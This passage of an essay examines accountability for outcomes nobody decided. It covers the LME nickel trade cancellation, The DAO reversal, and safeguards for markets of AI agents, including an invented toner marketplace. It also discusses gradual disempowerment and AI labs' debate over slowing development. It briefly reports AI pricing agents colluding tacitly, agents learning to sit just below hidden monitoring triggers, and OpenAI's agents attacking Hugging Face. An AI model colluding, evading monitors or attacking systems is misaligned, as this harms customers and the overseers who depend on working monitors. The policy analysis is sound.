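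Elliott had more success arguing that it should have had a hearing, but still lost. The High Court had said that the LME had wide discretion over whom to consult. Males disagreed, because a court must decide for itself whether a procedure was fair. Anyone whom a decision would seriously harm should normally have a chance to object first, unless this is impossible, impractical or pointless, and judges should examine such reasons very closely. Males examined the reasons in this case and accepted them. An open meeting would have taken much of the day, and few traders would have discussed their positions and possible defaults in front of competitors. Meanwhile, LME Clear would have lacked enough margin, and firms in danger would have gone on trading other metals. The notice at 08:15 had also warned that the LME might reverse the morning's trades, which gave anyone who objected almost four hours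 to say so.

Members were told in the notice to contact their relationship managers, but Elliott was not a member. Several members had called or messaged the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, about their likely margin calls, and at least one urged him to cancel the trades. Males thought Elliott's lack of a similar chance to comment didn't matter because it could not identify anything it would have said that might have changed the result. It suggested only letting the trades stand and using the previous day's price for margin, which the executives had already rejected. Males may be right, but a fund with $456 million at stake could have argued for that option harder than anyone at the meeting had reason to.

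On the substance, the judges asked whether the decision was rational, not whether they would have made it themselves. Chamberlain did not know why the price had risen, or that his own staff had suspended a control on prices at about 04:49. Males held that he didn't need to know, because an extreme rise that world events did not explain was enough for him to conclude that the market had become disorderly. Courts intervene over a lack of investigation only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Someone with the power to cancel an outcome can therefore do so without tracing it to anybody, which is an advantage when the tracing might take years.

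Elliott also claimed that the LME had taken its property. This claim mattered because a British statute protects exchanges from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. Males, unlike the High Court, was inclined to treat Elliott's agreed sales as property, but held that the LME had not interfered with them because Elliott's right to the price had always been subject to lawful cancellation. The LME's own page, *Judicial review*, records that the Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal on 29 January 2025 and that three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases.

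### How a power to cancel creates a decision

Elliott's case was not strong enough to win, but it had a decision to challenge (the cancellation), a respondent (the LME), a legal standard (public law), a forum (the courts) and a possible remedy (damages). A firm facing ruin because of the price at six that morning had none of these. It could not ask a court to review the price of $101,365, because nobody had decided on it.

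The LME's power to cancel trades gave both sides a decision to challenge, because once an exchange can undo an outcome and has to consider doing so, leaving it alone is also a decision. If the LME had let the trades stand, a firm with a short position could have asked for its reasons and tried to have them reviewed. The firm would probably have lost, since a rationality test gives a regulator wide discretion. Philip Pettit's requirement that a challenger have some prospect of success is therefore only weakly met, whether the exchange cancels the trades or lets them stand. But the LME's executives had to justify their decision in a way that no one has ever had to justify a market price. They had to disclose their spreadsheets, explain each option they had rejected and defend their reasoning in two courts.

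Before the crisis, the LME's controls rejected trades outside set price bands only until the parties confirmed that they meant them. These bands caught typing errors but did nothing to stop a genuine squeeze. The American bands block genuine trades as well. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British exchanges, fined the LME about £9.2 million for inadequate systems and controls, the authority's first such action against a British exchange. The LME had left fairly junior staff in charge overnight without preparing them to recognise a disorderly market and alert senior managers.

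The cancellation and the fine can both be justified, because cancelling may have been the best option left by 09:00 on 8 March even if the LME was at fault for needing it. But the fine was worth only about $12 million, and none of it went to Elliott, which said it had lost $456 million.

### Letting the result stand and paying for it

An exchange can compensate people for their losses instead of cancelling trades. Nasdaq did this in 2012, after its systems failed on the first day of trading in Facebook's shares and left brokers unsure for hours whether their orders had gone through. It let the trades stand and set aside up to $62 million for member firms, whose claimed losses were several times larger. Nobody had one of two linked trades cancelled while the other stood, but most of the losses went uncompensated.

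Nasdaq was an obvious choice to pay compensation because its own system had failed. When nobody decided an outcome, the money has to come from people less connected to it, such as all the market's users. This works like insurance and can be fair if people contribute before they know who will need the money, but it is slow. The firms with short positions in nickel needed money by nine in the morning, and a fund that paid out six months later would not have kept them from defaulting.

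An exchange could cancel the trades to stop the crisis and later pay those who had traded in good faith part of their lost profit. The best argument against paying Elliott is that its profit came from the same disorder that threatened everyone else. Males similarly observed that Elliott had acquired its rights in exceptional conditions and because of them. This argument would be weaker against a trader who had sold nickel at an ordinary price just after midnight and whose sale was also cancelled.

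### A reversal that nobody could order

In June 2016 somebody took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the Ethereum ledger, whose currency is ether. The fund's program paid out a withdrawal before updating the investor's balance, so the thief could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the update. Somebody had caused this outcome, though nobody knew who, and nobody had the power to undo it. No exchange ran the ledger, and a court would have had to give orders to thousands of computer owners around the world.

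The fund's rules kept the thief from spending the ether for about a month. Ethereum's developers used the time to write software that would move the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim their money. About 87% of the votes in an online poll favoured this, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network switched to the new software. Others objected that a ledger isn't worth much if a majority can rewrite it, and kept running the old software, whose ledger is now called Ethereum Classic. The switch reversed the theft only on the new ledger, so the thief still had the ether on the old one.

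People who opposed the reversal on Ethereum could refuse to install it and leave, because anyone can copy a ledger, but they had no right to reasons or a hearing. Elliott had a right to reasons, and to a court's view of whether it should have had a hearing, but it could not trade in a version of the market where its sales still counted. Making a copy would not help with nickel, which somebody eventually has to deliver, or with jobs, since the forty employers have only one set of vacancies.

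The developers had more power than this account of thousands of independent owners suggests. The most widely used version of the software adopted the reversal unless its operator opted out. Somebody chose that default, and people who disliked the choice had no way to appeal it.

### When a reversal can work

| | Flash crash | Nickel | The DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the first affected transaction to the reversal | A few hours | About twelve hours | Just over a month |
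| What had happened in between | Buyers had resold some of the shares | No metal was due for three months | The thief could not yet spend the ether |
| Power to reverse | General rules on erroneous trades, with the 60% line chosen afterwards | A general power for exceptional cases | None |

Reversing an outcome requires records that identify every affected transaction and its parties. The London Metal Exchange had such records, so it could email each member a file listing the trades to reverse. Price records alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not whose trades to cancel.

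Outcomes get harder to undo over time mainly because people act on them. The DAO's losses could still be reversed after a month because the ether hadn't been moved, but cancelling a trade after two minutes was too late for the buyer who had already resold his shares at $30. If every transaction leads to two more, there are 1,023 to unwind after ten rounds. People might take weeks to get that far, but AI agents that buy from one another could do it in under a minute, which is a reason to have a clearance period before their transactions become final. Some results can't be undone after even one step, such as when a child has already taken the wrong dose that the clinic's agent recorded.

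Finally, people need to know beforehand that someone can reverse the outcome and roughly when they will do so. The Americans moved towards exact numbers, while the English judges accepted the word "exceptional". Exact numbers suit a halt, which has to work in seconds and does limited damage if it is triggered unnecessarily. A power to cancel probably needs some discretion, because the next crisis may differ from the last. That discretion is easier to accept if the person using it has to give reasons, hear from those who will lose as well as those who will gain, and face a court afterwards.

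The thousand sellers' prices meet almost none of these conditions. By the time a buyer notices, after a year, that everything has cost 10% too much, she has used what she bought and the sellers have spent the money. No one ever had the power to cancel the sales. She could only ask for compensation, and only if someone owed it to her.

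## Building systems of agents whose joint outcomes can be challenged

People who build a market for AI agents can decide before the first sale who can undo a joint outcome and who is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents, and how much the builders can decide in advance depends on which one applies.

| Setting | Who can observe the joint outcome | Who can act on it | Who could be made to answer |
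|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | The operator of the shared platform, if members must give it data | The operator, and each member for its own agents | Whoever the agreement or a law names |
| No one governs the whole | Nobody, except in fragments | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Nobody, unless a law names someone |

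The employer whose three agents read CVs, score interviews and rank candidates is in the first row. It can collect every log and stop any agent, so it can hardly claim that it had no control over the ranking. Even if each agent passes its own tests, the three may still fail as a group, so the employer should test them together over many rounds, as Reid and colleagues advise, and keep checking the final ranking.

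The second row has a less obvious weakness because most of the safeguards that Reid and colleagues suggest for shared settings depend on what the members promise one another, including how they will settle disputes. When pricing agents collude, the companies that run them usually gain at their customers' expense, and customers who aren't party to the sellers' agreement can't use its dispute clause.

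An organisation can also move down the table without changing anything itself. If customers start sending their own agents to talk to a company's service agent, the company no longer governs the whole system.

### Knowing whose agents they are

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many of the parts for such a system. The paper compares them to traffic lights and roundabouts, as opposed to driving lessons, because they shape how agents interact without changing the agents themselves. It focuses mostly on harms that a particular agent causes and sets aside diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment, so its proposals need some adapting to outcomes that nobody decided.

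The first proposal is identity binding, which means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent ID is more specific because it marks one running copy of an agent. An investigator can use it to tell two copies of the same program apart, or to connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

When a single agent does harm, the victim can use its identity to find out whom to bring a complaint against. When many agents produce an outcome together, identity is useful mainly for counting the parties behind them. If forty sellers raise their prices together, the operator needs to know whether they are forty companies or one company with forty accounts, because a single company would have decided the increase itself. Agents can far outnumber the people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,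 security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person.

Tying every agent to a person also reduces anonymity, which Chan and colleagues warn can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the identities and reveal them only when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. To help count owners, the intermediary might only have to confirm that two accounts have different owners, without revealing any names.

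### Records that join up

Logs from forty companies are of little use if nobody can combine them. Reid and colleagues propose that each company record what its own agents do, sign each part of the record, and label it with identities that all the companies recognise. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. It doesn't prove that the record is true. If a supplier's log shows that its agent recommended a price of $101 and the shop's log shows $110, at least one log is wrong, but neither company can change its signed version without detection.

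These records can become a form of surveillance, according to Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which grew out of a workshop of thirty experts. For instance, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake needs an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues recommend keeping records in layers and judging a design by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. In a marketplace, a buyer who thinks prices are too high needs to see average prices and costs, but not other people's shopping lists. A reviewer might also need to see the instructions sellers gave their agents.

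Governments have begun to work on this, but slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan wrote that June that the initiative treats agent identity as a core research priority, and that a NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to systems of many agents. The concept paper is not yet a standard that a court or customer could hold a company to. OpenTelemetry, a separate project, has published conventions for recording what agents do.

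Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for such systems. Reid and colleagues list it among the guidance for organisations that govern their own agents, so it is most useful in the first of the three settings. In June, Srinivasan complained that much of the technology for tracing agents was taking shape but no law required anyone to use it. Such a law would give a challenger evidence, but she would still need someone to consider it.

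### Watching the whole market

In a shared marketplace, the operator's software can look for sellers that move their prices in step, or for buyers that all switch supplier at once. Reid and colleagues suggest connecting this monitoring to circuit breakers with several levels, which first slow the agents down and pause the whole system only if that fails.

They also say that where agents draw on a shared resource, the operator must hide the trigger from participants, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just short of it. This makes outcomes hard to contest, since people can't object to a limit they can't see. A sensible compromise is to publish the limit on the outcome and keep secret only the statistical tests that look for agents hiding a breach.

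Software could also correct the outcome automatically. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated up to 100 agents under a program that detects harmful patterns and almost immediately adjusts the agents' goals or behaviour. The program prevented collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations he tested. That is encouraging, but real sellers would probably object to a marketplace rewriting their agents' goals. Their objection would be reasonable, because somebody chose the program's definition of harm, and the people who lose money from its corrections should be able to contest that choice.

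No single safeguard is likely to be enough. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends four layers: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. It accepts that layers make a system robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons. This may be hard to achieve because so many safeguards depend on knowing who is behind each account. Someone with a thousand fake accounts could mislead the monitoring, flood the complaints procedure and collect refunds.

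### Time to object

A clearance period is a wait between a sale and the moment it becomes final. Reid and colleagues propose it mainly for owners whose agents exceed their limits. In their example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to spend more than the new limit allows. A clearance period would give the company time to notice.

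A challenge period can work for joint outcomes too, but only if monitoring can trigger an extension, because no individual buyer will discover overnight that prices across a whole market have drifted upwards.

Reid and colleagues also discuss delays before an agent's decision takes effect. Suppose thousands of households' agents all switch to the cheapest electricity supplier. That supplier then raises its price, so they switch to the next one. A delay before each switch could dampen this cycle, while a clearance period would only make the switches easier to undo.

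Sellers won't like letting customers undo orders because, as Chan and colleagues note, it makes demand harder to predict. Easy reversals can also make developers less careful to prevent their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for the protection, as insurers do with premiums and deductibles.

### Someone who has to answer

None of these parts obliges anybody to respond. To create that obligation, the rules need to name a duty-holder, set a threshold at which it must review the outcome, and give the people affected standing, the right to bring a challenge. The duty-holder then has to act on a breach no matter who caused it, as with Europe's air-quality limits.

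The duty has to come with the means to fulfil it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act, and procedures for handling challenges. Without these, blame tends to fall on whoever is nearest. An employee who approves an agent's final output may never have seen the step that went wrong, or had time to look for it. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to particular roles beforehand. This makes sense when no single culprit was decisive, but it could also turn whoever holds the role into a scapegoat. It would be safer to give the duty to the organisation, and to separate putting things right from deciding who was at fault.

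A duty-holder may also come to serve the people it is supposed to watch. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because sites with something to hide had more to gain from the seal. A marketplace operator that takes a percentage of each sale may have a similar conflict of interest, because it earns more when prices rise, so its refusal to act shouldn't be final.

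### An invented marketplace

Suppose a marketplace has 200 product categories and sells $20 million of goods a day, or $100,000 in each category. Sellers' agents set the prices and customers' agents do the buying. One category is printer toner, with 40 sellers. A cartridge costs $80 wholesale and normally sells for $100, so the margin is 20% of the price. Customers buy 1,000 a day. (The marketplace and all its figures are invented.)

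Everyone who joins accepts these rules:

- Every payment waits 24 hours before it reaches the seller.
- If the average margin in a category exceeds 25% for a day, the operator holds that day's payments for an extra day. If it exceeds 25% again the next day, the operator must open a review and hold the category's payments until the case is over.
- If 300 recent customers in a category sign a petition, an outside reviewer must decide the case. They have a day to do this after the operator closes a review, and they can also petition when there has been no alarm.
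- The operator must bring the margin back to 25%, whoever caused the excess.

The operator calculates margins from a published index of wholesale prices, because sellers could inflate any costs they reported themselves.

One Monday, toner sells for $110. The sellers' agents have each learned that rivals match every price cut, so they have stopped cutting prices. The margin is now $30 on $110, or 27.3%, and at midnight the operator keeps Monday's $110,000 on hold. The same thing happens on Tuesday, so a review opens.

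On Wednesday the operator closes the review and publishes its reason, a shortage of toner. The operator takes a 10% commission, so it earns an extra dollar on every cartridge. By Thursday night, 412 accounts have signed a petition. The identity service finds that 60 of them belong to people who had already signed, leaving 352 valid signatures.

The outside reviewer spends Friday and Saturday on the case. Wholesale prices haven't risen and the sellers have plenty of stock, so there is no shortage. The signed logs contain no messages between sellers, and the agents' instructions are only to maximise profit. But according to the logs, 31 of the 40 agents usually matched a rival's price cut within an hour. The reviewer concludes that no seller broke a rule, but that the operator must still bring the margin down.

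At a 25% margin, a cartridge that costs the seller $80 would sell for $80 ÷ 0.75, or $106.67. Buyers have paid $110 since Monday, so they get $3.33 back per cartridge, a total of $20,000 on 6,000 cartridges. The operator also agrees to wait a day before showing sellers' agents their rivals' prices. It will do this for a month and then measure the margin again. The delay will work only if sellers can't send disguised buying agents to look up today's prices. A seller that paid $90 per cartridge, not $80, can object and produce its invoices.

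The remedy gives nothing to buyers whose payments cleared before Monday, and the others still paid $6.67 more than the usual price. A lower limit would protect buyers better but would cause more false alarms.

### What the procedure costs

By Saturday night the operator is holding six days of toner payments, or $660,000, compared with about $100,000 normally. At 8% interest a year, the extra delay costs the sellers about $300 in total. A small seller that needs Monday's money to restock on Thursday could lose much more. The operator could avoid most of these losses by releasing 90% of each payment after the usual 24 hours, since the $11 held back would easily cover a refund of $3.33.

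The ordinary clearance period costs more because it applies to every sale. It withholds $20 million from sellers at all times, which at 8% costs $1.6 million a year, or about 2 cents on a $100 sale. By comparison, if toner stayed at $110 for a year, its buyers would pay an extra $3.65 million.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose the daily margin in a healthy category follows a bell curve around 20%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It will exceed 25% by chance on about 0.62% of days. That is two or three days a year for toner alone, but about 453 false alarms a year across 200 categories. If each one opened a review, the operator would have more than one review a day and would probably soon be closing them unread.

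Requiring a second day above the limit cuts this to about three false reviews a year if each day's margin is independent of the previous day's. Margins on consecutive days are probably related, however. If half of all high days are followed by another high day, there will be about 227 false reviews a year. The operator should therefore test the rule on its past prices before adopting it. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

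People will also try to abuse the petition. If this marketplace had as many accounts per person as Moltbook, four people could produce 300 signatures. Counting only signatures from customers who have bought something makes this more expensive, since 300 fake customers would have to spend $33,000 on toner. A large seller might still organise a petition to deprive smaller rivals of cash, which is another reason to release most of each payment.

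Some signatures may come from real owners who never chose to sign. If a popular buying agent signs every petition that might save its owner money, 300 signatures could arrive seconds after any price rise, and the resulting flood of reviews would itself be an outcome nobody decided on. The rules should require each owner to confirm the signature.

Sellers' agents may learn to settle at a margin of 24.9%, just below the limit that triggers an alarm. Customers could still petition, but their petitions would fail unless the reviewer could lower that limit.

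### Where nobody is in charge

If the same 40 sellers traded on 40 separate websites, most of this would stop working. No operator could calculate the margin, hold the payments or make the sellers accept a refund rule.

The first gap is identity. Reid and colleagues explain that the technical standards for agents' credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The closest model is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates that browsers can check. Nobody has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. Even if somebody did, they would have no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential was no longer valid.

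Stopping a problem that spreads from one platform to another is just as hard. Reid and colleagues point out that the platforms' operators have no forum for acting together, and that it is unclear how the law would protect them if they halted other people's business. Agents that people run on their own computers have no provider watching them. Chan and colleagues suggest that other agents could report incidents involving them, but such reports may be false, and there is little to investigate when an agent is anonymous.

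In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in insulated markets instead of on the open internet. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check what they do before it affects the real world. They concede that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents' money has to connect with the existing financial system. Any such connection could also let a crisis spread beyond the market. Buyers in an insulated market would have an operator to complain to, but sellers that benefit from having no operator would have little reason to join.

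Payment companies may be the nearest thing to an operator that the open internet has. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise agents to buy things since January 2026, and that the shop and banks involved can recognise when an agent made the purchase. A payment company could perhaps delay such payments or refuse unidentified agents. But it doesn't know what the goods cost the seller, so it couldn't calculate a margin, and no one has given it a duty to control prices. Being easy to reach isn't a good enough reason to hold it responsible.

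A buyer who deals with those 40 websites can complain about one seller or ask a competition authority to examine the market. Better logs and identities for the agents would give her stronger evidence, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to answer for overall prices. That would require a law, and if the sellers were in a dozen countries, their governments would first have to agree on who should enforce it.

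## Slow economy-wide outcomes and the pace of AI development

A law about overall prices needs a legislature that wants to pass it and courts that will apply it. Some outcomes could make both less likely. For example, if AI gradually took over most of the work in an economy, governments might have less reason to listen to the people who used to do that work, including their complaints about AI.

### Why institutions serve people

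Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their society through ordinary decisions to use AI wherever it is better or cheaper. In their account, machines need not suddenly seize power, as they do in many other accounts of an AI catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and states mostly give people roughly what they want. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. A company needs staff who turn up and customers with money. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate,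 and even a dictator needs people to work for the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could end institutions' dependence on people without anyone deciding that it should. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to a firm that doesn't. As wages shrink, people spend less, and companies find other customers. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens. Culture could also come to depend less on people. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

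In the milder version of this future, people stay rich through shares or government payments but decide very little. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be permanent and might end in extinction, and they say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

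### No event and a moving baseline

Someone who wanted to contest this process would struggle to say when it happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. Suppose 500 employers in a region each replace a few clerks with AI agents every year. A clerk can contest her own dismissal, but she will win only if her employer broke a rule, and her victory won't affect the other 499 employers. If she complained about the whole trend, an American court would probably tell her what the Supreme Court said about the federal land complaint, that she had given one name to many separate decisions.

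She would also need a baseline, and the obvious ones, such as the previous year's figure, change over time. Suppose labour's share of national income starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point a year, and the law requires an official body to act if the share drops by more than two points between annual reviews. After twenty years the share is down to 40% and the body has never had to act. A fixed floor of 55% would have required it to act in the sixth year.

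Deciding what the floor should measure is harder. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Wages would therefore look reassuring for years, and total output could keep growing even during the collapse. Opinion surveys might not help either, because culture shapes what people want, and people who grew up with AI advisers might not miss making their own decisions.

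Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They admit that many of these measures have no outside reference point for a healthy level. This is a good reason to set a floor early. Today's labour share of income isn't necessarily the right floor, but people would at least be choosing it before they got used to a lower one.

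### Investors who never met

Even when a fixed floor has clearly been breached, some body has to enforce it, and that body may depend on the process that caused the breach. Jaarte wrote his account of diffuse collectives, which also covers the two chemical plants on Bart's river, mainly to explain a case he calls Capital Flight. Voters elect a government that promises to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen unions. Hundreds of investors, without consulting one another, signal that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. No single investor matters much, but if they all left, they would cause a recession and the government would probably lose the next election, so it drops its programme.

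In Pettit's terms, the voters had authorial control because they chose the government. But the investors ended up with something like an editor's power to send its policies back, although nobody had given them that power and they never had to explain themselves. Jaarte points to real examples. Large-scale capital flight played a central role when François Mitterrand's government in France, elected in 1981, abandoned many of its economic plans. The threat of capital flight alone was a key reason most rich countries cut their tax rates between 1986 and 1990.

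Ordinary people can also put pressure on a government by striking, boycotting or moving abroad, but Jaarte argues that they are less able to do so than investors. An investor can send money abroad and stay at home, while a worker has to go with her labour, and many people lack the spending power or the kind of job that would make a boycott or strike hurt. A better defence of the investors than this comparison is that they are telling the government something true about what its policy will cost. But a government can learn that from a forecast. The investors' threat also gives people's opinions weight according to their wealth, and the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of the country's stock market wealth.

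If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would make this imbalance much worse. The table shows a hypothetical country that raises 100 units of revenue, before and after AI takes over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's wages and spending | 80 | 30 |
| Revenue from AI companies | 10 | 60 |
| Other revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if half the AI companies leave | 5 | 30 |
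| Loss if half the people stop working and spending | 40 | 15 |

The companies' threat becomes six times as costly to the government, and the people's threat becomes less than half as strong, although neither group has changed its plans. A government in the second column might sincerely want to slow the process down but be unable to afford it. People who want to contest such an outcome therefore have to start while the government still needs them.

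### Would anyone stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that new technology has usually made people better off. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly everything.

A second objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If the economy stops paying people, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who live on government payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them. Links between institutions also don't always protect the public. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence governments and popular attitudes.

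This shows that the protection isn't automatic, but it may still hold. Retired people in many democracies do no paid work and still get decent pensions, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those countries still depend on workers who expect to retire. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives, though Norway never stopped needing its workers.

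*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and investors' confidence, and a society in which most people were losing their incomes might not keep all of these going. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require fast progress, but progress must continue until machines can outcompete people in almost every role, and a serious enough disruption could stop it before then.

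One could also object that somebody is choosing these outcomes, because a fairly small number of companies decide how quickly AI improves. People inside those companies have been arguing about this since the summer of 2026.

### The companies that say they can't slow down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge wasn't law, but outsiders could hold the company to it.

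In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI was blunter, saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). The signatories added that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

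Anthropic's chief executive had signed too. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, he wrote, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

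1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow anything.

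Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

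According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

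### How much one company can change

"We can't slow down alone" could mean that a company can't delay its own models, or that a delay wouldn't affect the frontier, meaning the most capable models that anyone has. The first claim is false. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no security incident had prompted this. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Six weeks evidently didn't ruin the company, though one morning's trading doesn't prove that investors would tolerate a year's delay.

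The second claim depends on who is ahead. Suppose the leading company is ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it delays its next model by six weeks, it still gets there first, and the frontier arrives six weeks later than it would have. If it delays by twenty weeks, the rival gets there after ten. So, if the rivals carry on as before,

delay to the frontier = the smaller of the leader's own delay and its lead.

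A company that isn't leading can't delay the frontier by itself. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that slowed down could usually delay the frontier by only a few months if its rivals kept their pace. However, Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, so slowing down might take some pressure off the rivals, but it might also tempt them to overtake.

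Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever the other does, each scores higher by racing, so both race, although both would prefer to slow down together. A promise to slow down won't solve this, because each company has a reason to break it, so somebody has to penalise the company that races.

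But if the lone racer scores only 2.5, perhaps because a reckless model could ruin its maker too, each company would rather slow down as long as it is sure the other will. Evaluators who could confirm that the other company is slowing down might be enough to get both to do so. Amodei and Altman's public statements fit this second version better, but a company in the first version would have good reason to say the same things.

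The evaluators' reports will therefore matter a good deal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators aren't getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### Whether the pace has authors

In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI developers and the societies that govern them largely determine how dangerous AI turns out to be. He is writing about risk, but the same is true of the pace of development. People decide when to start training a model, whether to let it help design its successor, and when to release it. Only a handful of companies make these decisions at the frontier, and their leaders are publicly known. These companies have more influence over the pace of AI development than any of the thousand sellers had over the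 general price level.

On this view, "the race" describes what the companies are doing and doesn't excuse them from answering for it. By Braham and van Hees's test, a company escapes responsibility only if it had no reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to contribute to the outcome, and Anthropic's six weeks suggest that such opportunities exist. Chockler and Halpern's measure also assigns a company some responsibility when others would have produced the same outcome without it. If three companies would each reach some dangerous capability this year, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

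The companies can still fairly say that none of them sets the overall pace of AI development. A critic who persuaded one company to stop for a year might delay progress at the frontier by only two months. So it makes sense to treat each company's decisions as its own, and the overall pace as something a government could have limited but didn't.

The US government has already affected when AI models are available. By July, Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns, according to Fortune (2026). However, these measures affected who could use finished models, and a company can obey such an order and keep using the model internally to build the next one.

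### Who would have to answer

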